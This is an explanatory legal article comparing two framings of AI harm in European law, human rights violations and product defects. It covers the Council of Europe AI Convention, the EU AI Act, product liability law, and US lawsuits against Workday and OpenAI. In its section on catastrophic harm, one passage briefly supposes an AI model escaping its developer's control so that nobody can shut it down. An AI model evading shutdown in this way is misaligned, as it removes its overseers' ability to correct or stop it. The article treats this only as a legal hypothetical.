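# Rights violations or product defects: two ways of framing harm from advanced AI in law

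## What does it mean to call an AI harm a rights violation or a product defect?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, lawyers have two established ways to describe the harm. They can call it a violation of the person's rights, which a state has to prevent and put right, or a product failure, which the maker has to prevent or pay for. The description determines who owes a duty, when that duty begins and what the injured person can ask for.

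Europe has recent law of both kinds. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), a treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That year the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems and models on the EU market, entered into force, and the EU adopted a new directive on liability for defective products.

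### From a right to a violation

A right is a person's interest that the law protects by placing a duty on someone else. Under human rights law, that duty falls primarily on the state. The main European source is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a 1950 treaty separate from the Convention on AI. People who think a state has violated the ECHR can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg if the national courts have not given them a remedy. The court's judgments on Article 8, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, are good examples of how its judges reason.

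An *interference* is an act that intrudes on the protected interest, such as a police search of a flat or a telephone tap. A *violation* is an interference that the state cannot justify. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) sets out how the judges decide whether an interference is a violation. The Court's registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges.

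Judges at the European Court of Human Rights first ask whether the interference was lawful. National law has to allow it, and that law has to be accessible, clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and equipped with safeguards against abuse. If the state fails this test, it loses the case, whatever its purpose was. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 judgment on facial recognition, the Court strongly doubted that the Russian rules met this standard, because they allowed the processing of biometric data in connection with seemingly any court proceedings.

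Next the government has to name a legitimate aim, such as public safety, the prevention of crime or the protection of health. Judges usually deal with this point briefly. It is harder to establish that the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The government has to show a "pressing social need", which means more than showing that the measure was useful or reasonable. The measure must also be *proportionate*, meaning that the burden on the person is not excessive for the aim it serves. National authorities have some latitude in striking that balance. They have less when a case touches a core part of someone's identity and more when European states disagree on a moral question.

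A system that scans faces in a railway station may interfere with the privacy of everyone who walks past without violating anyone's rights, if a precise law authorises it, the safeguards work and the threat is serious enough. But no aim can justify interfering with certain other rights, such as the right not to be tortured.

Most AI systems belong to companies, and nobody can sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights. The ECHR covers harm by private parties through the *positive obligation*, a state's duty to protect people from harm. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), which concerned the covert filming of a naked child, the Court found that Sweden had violated the right to private life because no clear provision of Swedish law made such filming a crime. But states do not have to prevent every harm. The judges weigh the importance of the interest against the burden on the state, and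 consider whether the duty the applicant wants is narrow and precise or broad and indeterminate. States need effective criminal law against serious violence, but a civil claim may be enough protection against lesser wrongs.

Companies' obligations are less settled. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously welcomed a framework under which states have a *duty* to protect people from abuses by business, while companies have a *responsibility* to respect human rights. The difference in wording is deliberate, because no court enforces the responsibility. To fill that gap, the UN principles that put the framework into practice call on states to enforce laws "requiring business enterprises to respect human rights", a passage reproduced in *Pillar 1* by Shift, a non-profit organisation that specialises in the principles. Where a legislature has passed such a law, as many have against discrimination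 at work, a person can sue a company for violating a right.

### Products and defects

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines a *product* as any movable item, expressly including software. A product is *defective* when it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that legislation requires. A kitchen knife that cuts a careless cook is dangerous but not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a blunt knife. A kettle whose handle comes off when it is full is defective even if the maker took every care.

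*Product-safety regulation* applies before anyone gets hurt. The maker has to look for hazards, reduce them and document the work before first making the product available on the market. Public authorities can then demand corrections or order a withdrawal. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, place the core of the Act in this tradition, which also governs goods such as toys. An Oxford Law Blogs post (2025) likewise describes the Act's risk duties as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Under those duties, the provider of a high-risk system evaluates the risks, applies controls and then accepts the residual risk that it judges acceptable.

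*Product liability* applies after harm has occurred. An injured person sues the maker for compensation and has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless, which is why lawyers call the liability strict. The new EU rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and they cover only certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A breach of a safety rule can help a claimant prove a defect.

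Both framings allow some harm, but under different conditions. In a rights case, the court looks at the burden on a particular person and expects the state to justify it. In a product liability case, the court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and if it was, the maker owes nothing to an injured user. A hiring tool with a low overall error rate might therefore count as a safe product and still discriminate against an applicant because of her age. Both framings can also apply to the same event. A child's death, for example, may be evidence that a product was badly designed and that the state failed to protect children.

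| | Rights-violation framing | Product-defect framing: safety regulation | Product-defect framing: liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The state; companies too, where a statute binds them | The maker, with lesser duties on others who supply or use the product | The maker; for makers outside the EU, also the importer |
| What triggers it | An interference with a protected interest, or a failure to protect that interest | Placing the product on the market | Damage from a defective product |
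| What standard applies | Lawful, for a legitimate aim, necessary and proportionate; for positive obligations, a fair balance | The safety requirements in the legislation, with any remaining risk acceptable | The safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires |
| What must be proved | The applicant shows the interference or the lack of protection; the state has to justify it | The product breaks a requirement; no injury is necessary | Defect, damage and causal link; no need to show fault |
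| Who may complain | The person affected | Public authorities enforce; individuals can alert them | The injured person, or someone acting for that person |
| What remedy follows | A finding of violation, compensation, sometimes a change in the law | Correction, withdrawal, recall, fines | Compensation |

### Four cases

Two of the cases below have reached American courts, where neither the Convention nor the AI Act applies, but the same facts could just as easily arise in Europe. The other two are hypothetical.

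Derek Mobley, a man over 40, sent more than 100 applications to employers that use the platform of Workday, an American software company. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of them were rejected. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools penalise older people. In May 2025 a federal court let the age claim go forward as a collective action, though *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that the legal standard at that stage is low.

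More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group. Its arguments, which appear in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), suggest how hard this sort of harm is to establish. Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the decisions, since each employer switches on and configures the features. It argues that "there is no evidence" its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000 at all. It adds that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court has made no finding on whether the software discriminates.

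Mobley's claim fits the rights-violation framing because it rests on a statute against age discrimination and the wrong is unequal treatment. A rejected applicant seldom has the bodily injury or property damage that a product liability claim requires.

Adam Raine, an American teenager, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in August 2025. Four of the seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* concern defective design or failure to warn, which the family pleads as both strict product liability and negligence. One of the family's design arguments, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), is that OpenAI had technology to block users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. According to *AI Companies Could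 Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the underlying theory is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI disputes that it is to blame. According to ThePrint, the family's lawyer objected that the company was faulting Adam for breaking its terms and conditions.

Many similar suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A human rights lawyer looking at the same deaths would instead ask whether the state knew of a danger to children's lives and had adequate laws against it.

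Suppose a company updates a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and the new version flatters people slightly more or leans slightly further to one side on political questions. Each user changes a little, if at all. The effect on a whole electorate might be considerable, but no single user could prove in court that they were injured or that the update changed a particular opinion. Harm spread thinly over many people in this way is *diffuse*. If several companies' chatbots shift in the same direction and none would have had the effect alone, the harm is also *cumulative*.

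An AI model could give a small group the help it needs to release a pathogen that kills a large number of people. A model could also escape the control of its *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), leaving nobody able to shut it down. Compensation would be of little use after such a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and many of the people with a claim would be dead. To be useful, a legal duty must bind the developer before the harm occurs, perhaps while the model runs only on the developer's own computers and is not yet on any market.

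### A framing is not an instrument

A framing is a way of understanding a harm, while an instrument is a particular treaty or statute, including the compromises made in drafting it. The Convention and the AI Act are the obvious European instruments to compare, but the comparison is uneven. The Convention binds states and lets them choose how to deal with private companies, while the AI Act binds companies directly and in far more detail. The Convention will therefore look weak when applied to a company, but part of that weakness comes from what governments were willing to sign rather than from the rights framing.

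Kaminski and Selbst point out that the AI Act also has gaps: it gives individuals no right of redress, and its institutions monitor products on the market rather than hear fundamental rights cases. Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge that national courts may end up hearing claims under some of the Act's provisions. These gaps are not limits of the product-defect framing, because product liability exists so that injured people can sue. Rights can also bind companies, even though the Convention does so only indirectly. EU data protection law gives people rights against companies, and they can complain to a regulator and then go to court if they are dissatisfied with the outcome. Mobley's lawsuit is also against a company, a software vendor.

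Some legal instruments combine the two framings. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination may not work unless lawmakers and regulators account for the structural differences between the two traditions. If the Act protects a right poorly, the cause may therefore be the way it combines them.

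A rough way to tell whether a weakness lies in a particular law or in that type of law is to ask whether a better-drafted law of the same type would fix it. The EU could amend the AI Act to add a right to sue. It is harder to see how any product law could deal with harm from a product that was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect, or how a human rights court could take up a case without a person whose protected interest is at stake.

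## What does the Council of Europe AI convention require?

The Convention is an agreement between governments, each of which undertakes to adopt or keep laws and other measures on AI. It has no court of its own, and nobody can bring a case under it. Someone who wants a judgment still has to go to a national court or, under the ECHR, to the European Court of Human Rights.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 1, its purpose is to make activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from the first design to the system's retirement. The explanatory report published with the treaty lists data collection, model building, testing, supply and operation among the stages. The report is the best guide to what the negotiators meant, though it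 is not an authoritative interpretation. States may adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm.

Article 4 requires each state to keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations. According to the explanatory report, the negotiators did not intend to create any new human rights. The European Court of Human Rights' tests of lawfulness, legitimate aim and necessity therefore do not change. The AI convention adds measures that governments must have in place to keep existing rights effective when an AI system makes or influences a decision.

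Article 5 goes beyond individual rights. States must adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, and measures that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. These duties apply even if no individual can show an injury. As written, they cover a chatbot that shifts a whole electorate slightly to one side, a case that a human rights court would struggle to take up. But a state that has tried and failed to prevent such an effect has arguably still met its obligation.

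### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3 divides the treaty's scope in two. States must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. If a city uses software to rank applicants for social housing, every article applies, even if a contractor runs it.

For all other companies, a state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do so either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive obligations, to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and may change it at any time.

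The second option gives states wide discretion. According to the explanatory report, a state must do more than acknowledge a risk, but it does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. A government could therefore rely partly on an industry code of conduct.

The declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show both options in use. Norway declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. Suppose a ministry and a bank both screen job applicants with the software at issue in the Mobley case. The treaty fully covers the ministry in either country. The bank is subject to the treaty's principles in Norway, but in Ukraine its position depends on which measures the government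 decides are appropriate.

The two options may differ less than they appear to, because Chapters II to VI also leave most choices to the state. Under either option, a state must still meet its existing human rights obligations, including its positive obligations under the ECHR.

### What the treaty leaves out

The Convention does not cover matters of national defence. The wording of this exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

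The national security exemption is less complete. A state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of who carries it out. If an intelligence agency uses a system to protect national security and a hospital uses the same system to treat patients, only the agency's use is exempt. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

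The research exemption matters most for companies that train AI models. The Convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but it does cover testing done in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

That condition depends on how a developer runs a test, not on how capable the system is. The treaty can exclude a very capable model tested on sealed computers but covers a much weaker one that a company tries out on unsuspecting members of the public. The article sets no minimum for how likely or how serious the interference must be. It also does not name anyone to decide, before a test begins, whether the test meets the condition, so a state that wanted the condition to work would have to give some authority that job.

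The research exemption is also temporary. According to the explanatory report, once a developer releases a system, its design and development must in principle comply with the Convention too. One duty applies even to exempt research. Article 25 requires states to share relevant information, as appropriate, about significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research.

### The principles

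Articles 7 to 13 contain the principles that each state must put into effect in a manner appropriate to its own legal system.

| Article | Subject | What each state must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Adopt or keep measures to respect both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Have adequate requirements that fit the context and the risk, including on identifying AI-generated content |
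| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Ensure accountability for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Make AI activities respect existing equality law, and adopt measures aimed at overcoming inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | Protect both, with effective safeguards for individuals |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs |
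| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments, again "as appropriate"; the treaty only calls on states to do this |

Most of these could appear in any human rights document, but Article 12 mentions "adequate quality and security", and the explanatory report suggests that states could meet it with technical standards, assurance techniques and compliance schemes, which are the ordinary tools of product-safety regulation. Article 9 also allows a state to adapt its liability laws so that someone answers for the damage. The treaty is framed around rights, but it relies partly on product law.

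Article 10 is broader than the law Mobley is using, which requires him to show that a particular tool disadvantaged people over 40. In Article 10(2), states undertake to adopt measures to overcome inequalities, and the explanatory report mentions structural and historical inequalities. But the obligation extends only as far as each state's existing human rights commitments, and each state again chooses its measures.

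### Remedies, risk management and oversight

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. States must ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. Those people must receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. A rejected job applicant who doesn't know whether software scored her application needs this information before she can argue that it discriminated against her.

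Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". Human rights law does not normally have such a threshold. Even a small interference with private life calls for a remedy, though perhaps a less elaborate one. Because both articles use the word "significantly", the specific AI safeguards need not apply to lesser harms, and the convention does not settle who decides whether a harm is significant. Article 15 also covers chatbots that people might mistake for a human, but states need only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that users know they are talking to a machine.

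Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. Those measures have to:

- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how probable its effects are;
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake;
- continue throughout the lifecycle, with monitoring and documentation;
- require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes.

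The same article contains the treaty's only mention of a ban. If a state considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". A government that makes the assessment in good faith and decides against a ban has complied. Because the provision concerns uses of AI systems, it would also be an awkward basis for stopping a developer from training a model.

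Article 26 requires each state to set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Existing data protection authorities, equality bodies or human rights institutions could fill this role. The explanatory report describes independence as sufficient distance from the government and the legislature, but does not mention distance from AI companies. This omission is odd because those companies help write many of the technical standards.

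The participating governments meet in a Conference of the Parties. Under Article 23, it can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Each state must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The Conference cannot fine anyone or order a state to change its law. States that disagree about the treaty must settle the matter through negotiation or other peaceful means. A state can leave by giving notice, which takes effect a little over three months later.

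### An optional method for assessing risk

States and companies can use HUDERIA for the assessments. It is a method for working out how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It began as a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The committee that negotiated the Convention adopted the methodology in November 2024.

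The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* describes two complementary parts. The methodology sets out the general procedure. The second part, Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), helps the assessor systematically collect information about the system's context, design and deployment, and use it to work out what could go wrong and which controls would be proportionate. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, approved the COBRA materials on 25 February 2026 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). The complete edition that the Council of Europe (2026) published in April is for both public and private users.

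For a tool that ranks job applicants, the assessor would start with where an employer means to use it, whom it will rank, how its makers built it and how much weight recruiters will give its scores. From those facts the assessor would identify the rights at risk, in this case chiefly equal treatment and privacy, judge how serious the risk is and plan how to reduce it. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* also uses recruitment as an example, in which the remedy for a system biased against some groups might be to adjust the algorithm or add human controls. The assessor would repeat the process as the technology and the circumstances change.

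This resembles the risk management in product-safety regulation, except that a HUDERIA assessor starts with the people whose rights a particular use might affect, while a product engineer typically starts with the device's hazards. An assessor could therefore reach different conclusions about the same ranking tool when it is used in a small shop and when it is used in a national civil service.

The Council of Europe describes the HUDERIA methodology as stand-alone guidance that is neither mandatory nor meant as an aid to interpreting the Convention. A company can ignore it without breaking the treaty, and a state does not show that it complies with Article 16 just by using it.

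### What the negotiators took out

The Convention could have been stricter. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up an expert committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The options in the committee's study, published in December 2020, included an ordinary convention, which would have imposed concrete obligations and given rights to individuals, and a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to states. The study gave three reasons for the lighter form: detailed rules on AI might be premature, more governments would join, and rigid rules might hold back innovation.

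The negotiators chose to write a framework convention, but their first public draft, from June 2022, still looked rather like a statute. It covered AI activities by public and private actors, and it defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject" (the person affected by the AI). The July 2023 draft contained none of these definitions and no longer regulated private companies directly.

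The individual rights were removed at the same time. The 2022 draft would have given an AI subject the right to access the relevant records, to have a human review the decision and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. The final text drops the right to human review and replaces the other two with state obligations on access to information and notification, qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate".

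The 2022 draft also sorted risks into levels, with additional measures for systems that posed a significant level of risk. Some unacceptable risks would have required states to impose a full or partial ban if nothing else could reduce the danger, and others would have required a ban outright. These levels disappeared early in the negotiations, as did the national supervisory authorities' power to ban a system, which was missing from the revised draft of February 2023. Later drafts replaced "supervisory authorities" with "oversight mechanisms", the looser phrase in Article 26.

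Another deletion bears directly on the rights-violation framing. The 2022 draft required public bodies to have a proper legal basis for using an AI system and to consider beforehand whether the use was necessary and proportionate. This was close to the test that the European Court of Human Rights applies to an interference with private life, but it covered the use of AI as such. The revised draft limited the requirement to systems that substantially inform an official decision, and the drafters had removed it by July 2023. Public bodies in Europe are still subject to the test under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the person affected must now first show that the AI system interfered with a right.

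It is hard to say who wanted these changes. The Council of Europe published four drafts but keeps individual governments' positions confidential, as it does with its other treaties. Critics have blamed the United States, which took part as an observer, for weakening the safeguards, but nobody can check this from the published record.

None of these deletions follows from the rights framing itself. The Council of Europe worked in the same tradition when it modernised its data protection convention in 2018, and that convention gives people a specific right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone takes their views into account.

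Arguably, the Convention's abstract wording has not weakened its obligations. A law that attaches its main duties to a high-risk category gives companies a reason to stay out of that category. The AI Act lists software that helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, for instance, but exempts it if it poses no significant risk, such as when it performs only a narrow procedural task. Lawyers can dispute what counts as narrow or significant. The Convention's general obligations apply to every system that meets its wide definition and could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so companies cannot escape them by avoiding a high-risk classification. Courts can also extend broad principles, and might one day read the principle of human dignity as including a right, in some settings, to refuse to deal with a machine.

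The argument is sound about coverage, since the asylum software falls under the Convention however modest its task. It is less persuasive about how much a government has to do, because the obligations that cover so many systems mostly require some suitable measure to be in place, and existing measures may be enough. People also cannot bring cases under the Convention, so courts can develop the principles only through cases brought under the ECHR or national law.

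### One ratification so far

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The Dutch Treaty Database had the same figures in late October 2026 and gave no date of entry into force. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have also signed.

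The official lists show that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France is not listed as a signatory. This contradicts several websites that report the treaty took effect in 2025. For example, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) was updated in August 2025 to say that the treaty had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, with the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it.

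The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are members, but the EU has decided that it should join instead of them. Unless that changes, the three ratifications have to come from the 19 member states outside the EU. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last required ratification. For example, if the last of the four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

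### In the EU, the rights treaty works through product law

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The terms are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026). The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the EU's member states and is separate from the Council of Europe.

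When the EU ratified the Convention, it made the declaration that Article 3 requires. It chose the stricter option, as Norway had, of applying Chapters II to VI to private companies. It will do so "through the implementation of" the AI Act, though other EU laws "may also apply". The decision itself is firmer, requiring the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

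When the EU joins the Convention, it therefore adds no separate set of rules for companies that sell AI there. Their obligations come from the AI Act, whose core belongs to the product-safety tradition, and from any other EU law that applies to them. Although the Convention starts from human dignity, these companies experience it mainly as a list of requirements for putting a system on the market.

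The legal basis of the decision supports the same conclusion. The ministers relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for its single market. They had the EU join without its member states on the grounds that the Convention and the AI Act largely coincide. The Council of the European Union lists other relevant EU laws, including the rules on discrimination, data protection and online platforms, as well as product-safety legislation and the 1985 directive on liability for defective products, the predecessor of the 2024 directive.

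One of two possible gaps in the EU's route concerns testing before release. The EU's declaration covers companies that are "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, while the Convention covers the whole lifecycle, including tests before release if they could interfere with rights. A company that runs a risky test before it has put anything on the market is therefore within the Convention's scope but does not clearly fit the declaration's description. The EU would still be obliged to address the risk and would have to find another law to do so.

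The other difficulty is remedies. Article 14 requires effective remedies for human rights violations, while the AI Act, as Kaminski and Selbst point out, gives individuals no right of redress. The EU can reply that data protection law, discrimination law and product liability fill the gap. That is a good answer for a claim like Mobley's, since European discrimination law covers age, but a weaker one for someone whose harm none of those laws covers. Once the Convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties could make a recommendation on this. It may also have to decide how many votes the EU gets. The EU wants 27, one for each member state, and if it cannot get them, the European Commission is to propose letting the member states join the Convention alongside it.

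This sort of convergence was predicted under the name "Brussels side-effect". The name plays on the *Brussels effect*, the tendency of EU rules to spread because companies and governments elsewhere find it easier to follow them than to lose access to a large market. The EU hoped the AI Act would spread European values in this way, but exporting the Act can weaken the protection of the rights it was meant to promote. The Act protects fundamental rights largely through product safety, so the product-safety method spreads, along with its limits. The EU also has a reason to keep other agreements compatible with a law it has already negotiated. That pressure may lead a human rights organisation to fit its agreement around the Act when it could have tried a different approach to AI.

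The EU's ratification fits the prediction well, as does Article 27 of the Convention, under which EU countries apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, provided they respect the Convention's purpose. The drafting history fits less well. The negotiators removed the AI Act's two most recognisable features, its levels of risk and its direct obligations on companies, from the Convention. If the EU had simply imposed its own model, at least one of them would probably have survived. The Convention also takes its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rather than from the AI Act, though the two definitions are very similar.

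So far, the two framings have converged more in how the EU implements the Convention than in the Convention itself. The United Kingdom and Switzerland have signed the Convention but have not adopted the AI Act. If they ratify the Convention, they will have to decide for themselves how to apply it to companies, and it does not require them to use product law.

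## How does the AI Act turn rights into product requirements?

Since the 1980s, the EU has used much the same method to regulate toys, lifts and machinery. It overhauled this method in 2008 as the *New Legislative Framework*, and the AI Act extends it to software that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans. The EU had a practical reason to do this, since it has decades of experience harmonising product rules but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights.

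### From legal requirement to CE mark

The framework divides the work among legislators, standards bodies, manufacturers and national authorities. A toy goes through these steps:

1. Legislators write *essential requirements*, which describe the result a product must achieve. The law says that a toy must not choke a child but leaves out the test for small parts.
2. European standards bodies, which are private associations, write the test. Once the European Commission has published a reference to their standard in the EU's Official Journal, it is a *harmonised standard*. Manufacturers don't have to follow it, but those who do get a *presumption of conformity*: authorities assume that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers.
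3. The manufacturer carries out a *conformity assessment*, which means checking the product against the requirements and documenting the result. For some riskier products, a *notified body* (an independent testing organisation that a government has approved) has to take part.
4. The manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the toy complies, and it opens the whole EU market.
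5. National *market surveillance authorities* check products on sale and can order a correction, withdrawal or recall.

### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a software company in Rotterdam trains a tool on ten years of hiring decisions by several large employers. Their recruiters tended to prefer people under 40, so the tool learns to deduct points for each year since an applicant left school. The company wants to sell the tool to employers across the EU. The Act calls the company the *provider* and the employers that use the tool *deployers*.

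The provider first has to work out whether the tool is *high-risk*, the category that carries most of the Act's product requirements. AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device, or if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates.

Classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk category through how they describe a product. Suppose a company markets a general office assistant that could easily rank CVs. The assistant would count as high-risk unless the company consistently excluded recruitment in all its materials. Excluding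 it in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the assistant ranking CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation draft dates from May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026.

An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes a provider itself and takes on the provider's duties.

The requirements themselves are in Articles 9 to 15. The summary below follows AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the 2024 text.

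| Article | Requirement | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The provider treats age discrimination as a risk and tests for it against thresholds it chose beforehand |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for biases and correct them | The provider examines the old hiring decisions for a preference for younger people |
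| 11 and 12 | Document the design; build in automatic logs | An authority can later check how the provider built the tool and what the tool did |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions, including, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups | Employers learn how well the tool works for older applicants |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | A recruiter can disregard a score |
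| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The instructions state how accurate the tool is |

The Act prescribes *internal control* for recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, which means the provider assesses its own product. Nobody outside the company has to check that the tool meets these requirements before it goes on sale. After the assessment, the provider signs the declaration, adds a digital CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. An employer that buys the tool must have competent people oversee it, and must tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

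The provider has to keep monitoring the tool after the sale and correct it if it does not comply. A "serious incident" under the Act includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts even if nobody suffers physical harm. Article 82 requires a market surveillance authority to demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act if the authority finds that it still presents a risk to fundamental rights.

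Product regulation can catch a problem in a tool like this one earlier than a lawsuit can. A provider that compares scores by age group before launch can find the problem before the tool rejects anyone, whereas Derek Mobley sued after many rejections. But the provider also decides how large a remaining gap between age groups is acceptable.

### When the duties begin

Two events can trigger the provider's duties. *Placing on the market* means first supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model, even for free, for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. *Putting into service* means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. A supermarket chain that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants has therefore put the tool into service.

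Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This includes research aimed at a product, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* makes clear. The Rotterdam company could train its tool on biased data, test it in the office and then abandon it without breaking the Act. But if it launches the tool, it will need records of the tests and data choices it made during development, so the requirements still influence development indirectly.

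Research that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act must still comply with other EU law, so data protection rules apply to the CVs in the training data. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". To try the tool on actual applicants, the company needs a testing plan and, as a rule, their informed consent.

Article 2(6) separately excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the provisions are consistent. On this reading, Article 2(8) covers the work before a company starts using a system internally, the words "own use" bring the internal use under the Act, and Article 2(6) exempts only systems that serve no purpose except scientific research. Pistillo acknowledges that the question is still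 open. The answer matters little for the supermarket, whose hiring tool is plainly in service, but a great deal for frontier developers that use their best models internally.

The AI Act's research exemption depends mainly on whether the product has reached a market or a user. Unlike the Convention's exemption, it does not depend on how a test could affect people's rights.

### Grading a risk to a right

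In another version of their abstract, Almada and Petit warn that the structural differences they see between product safety and rights protection could leave the Act providing too little of both. They approach the problem through three themes from the literature on law and technology.

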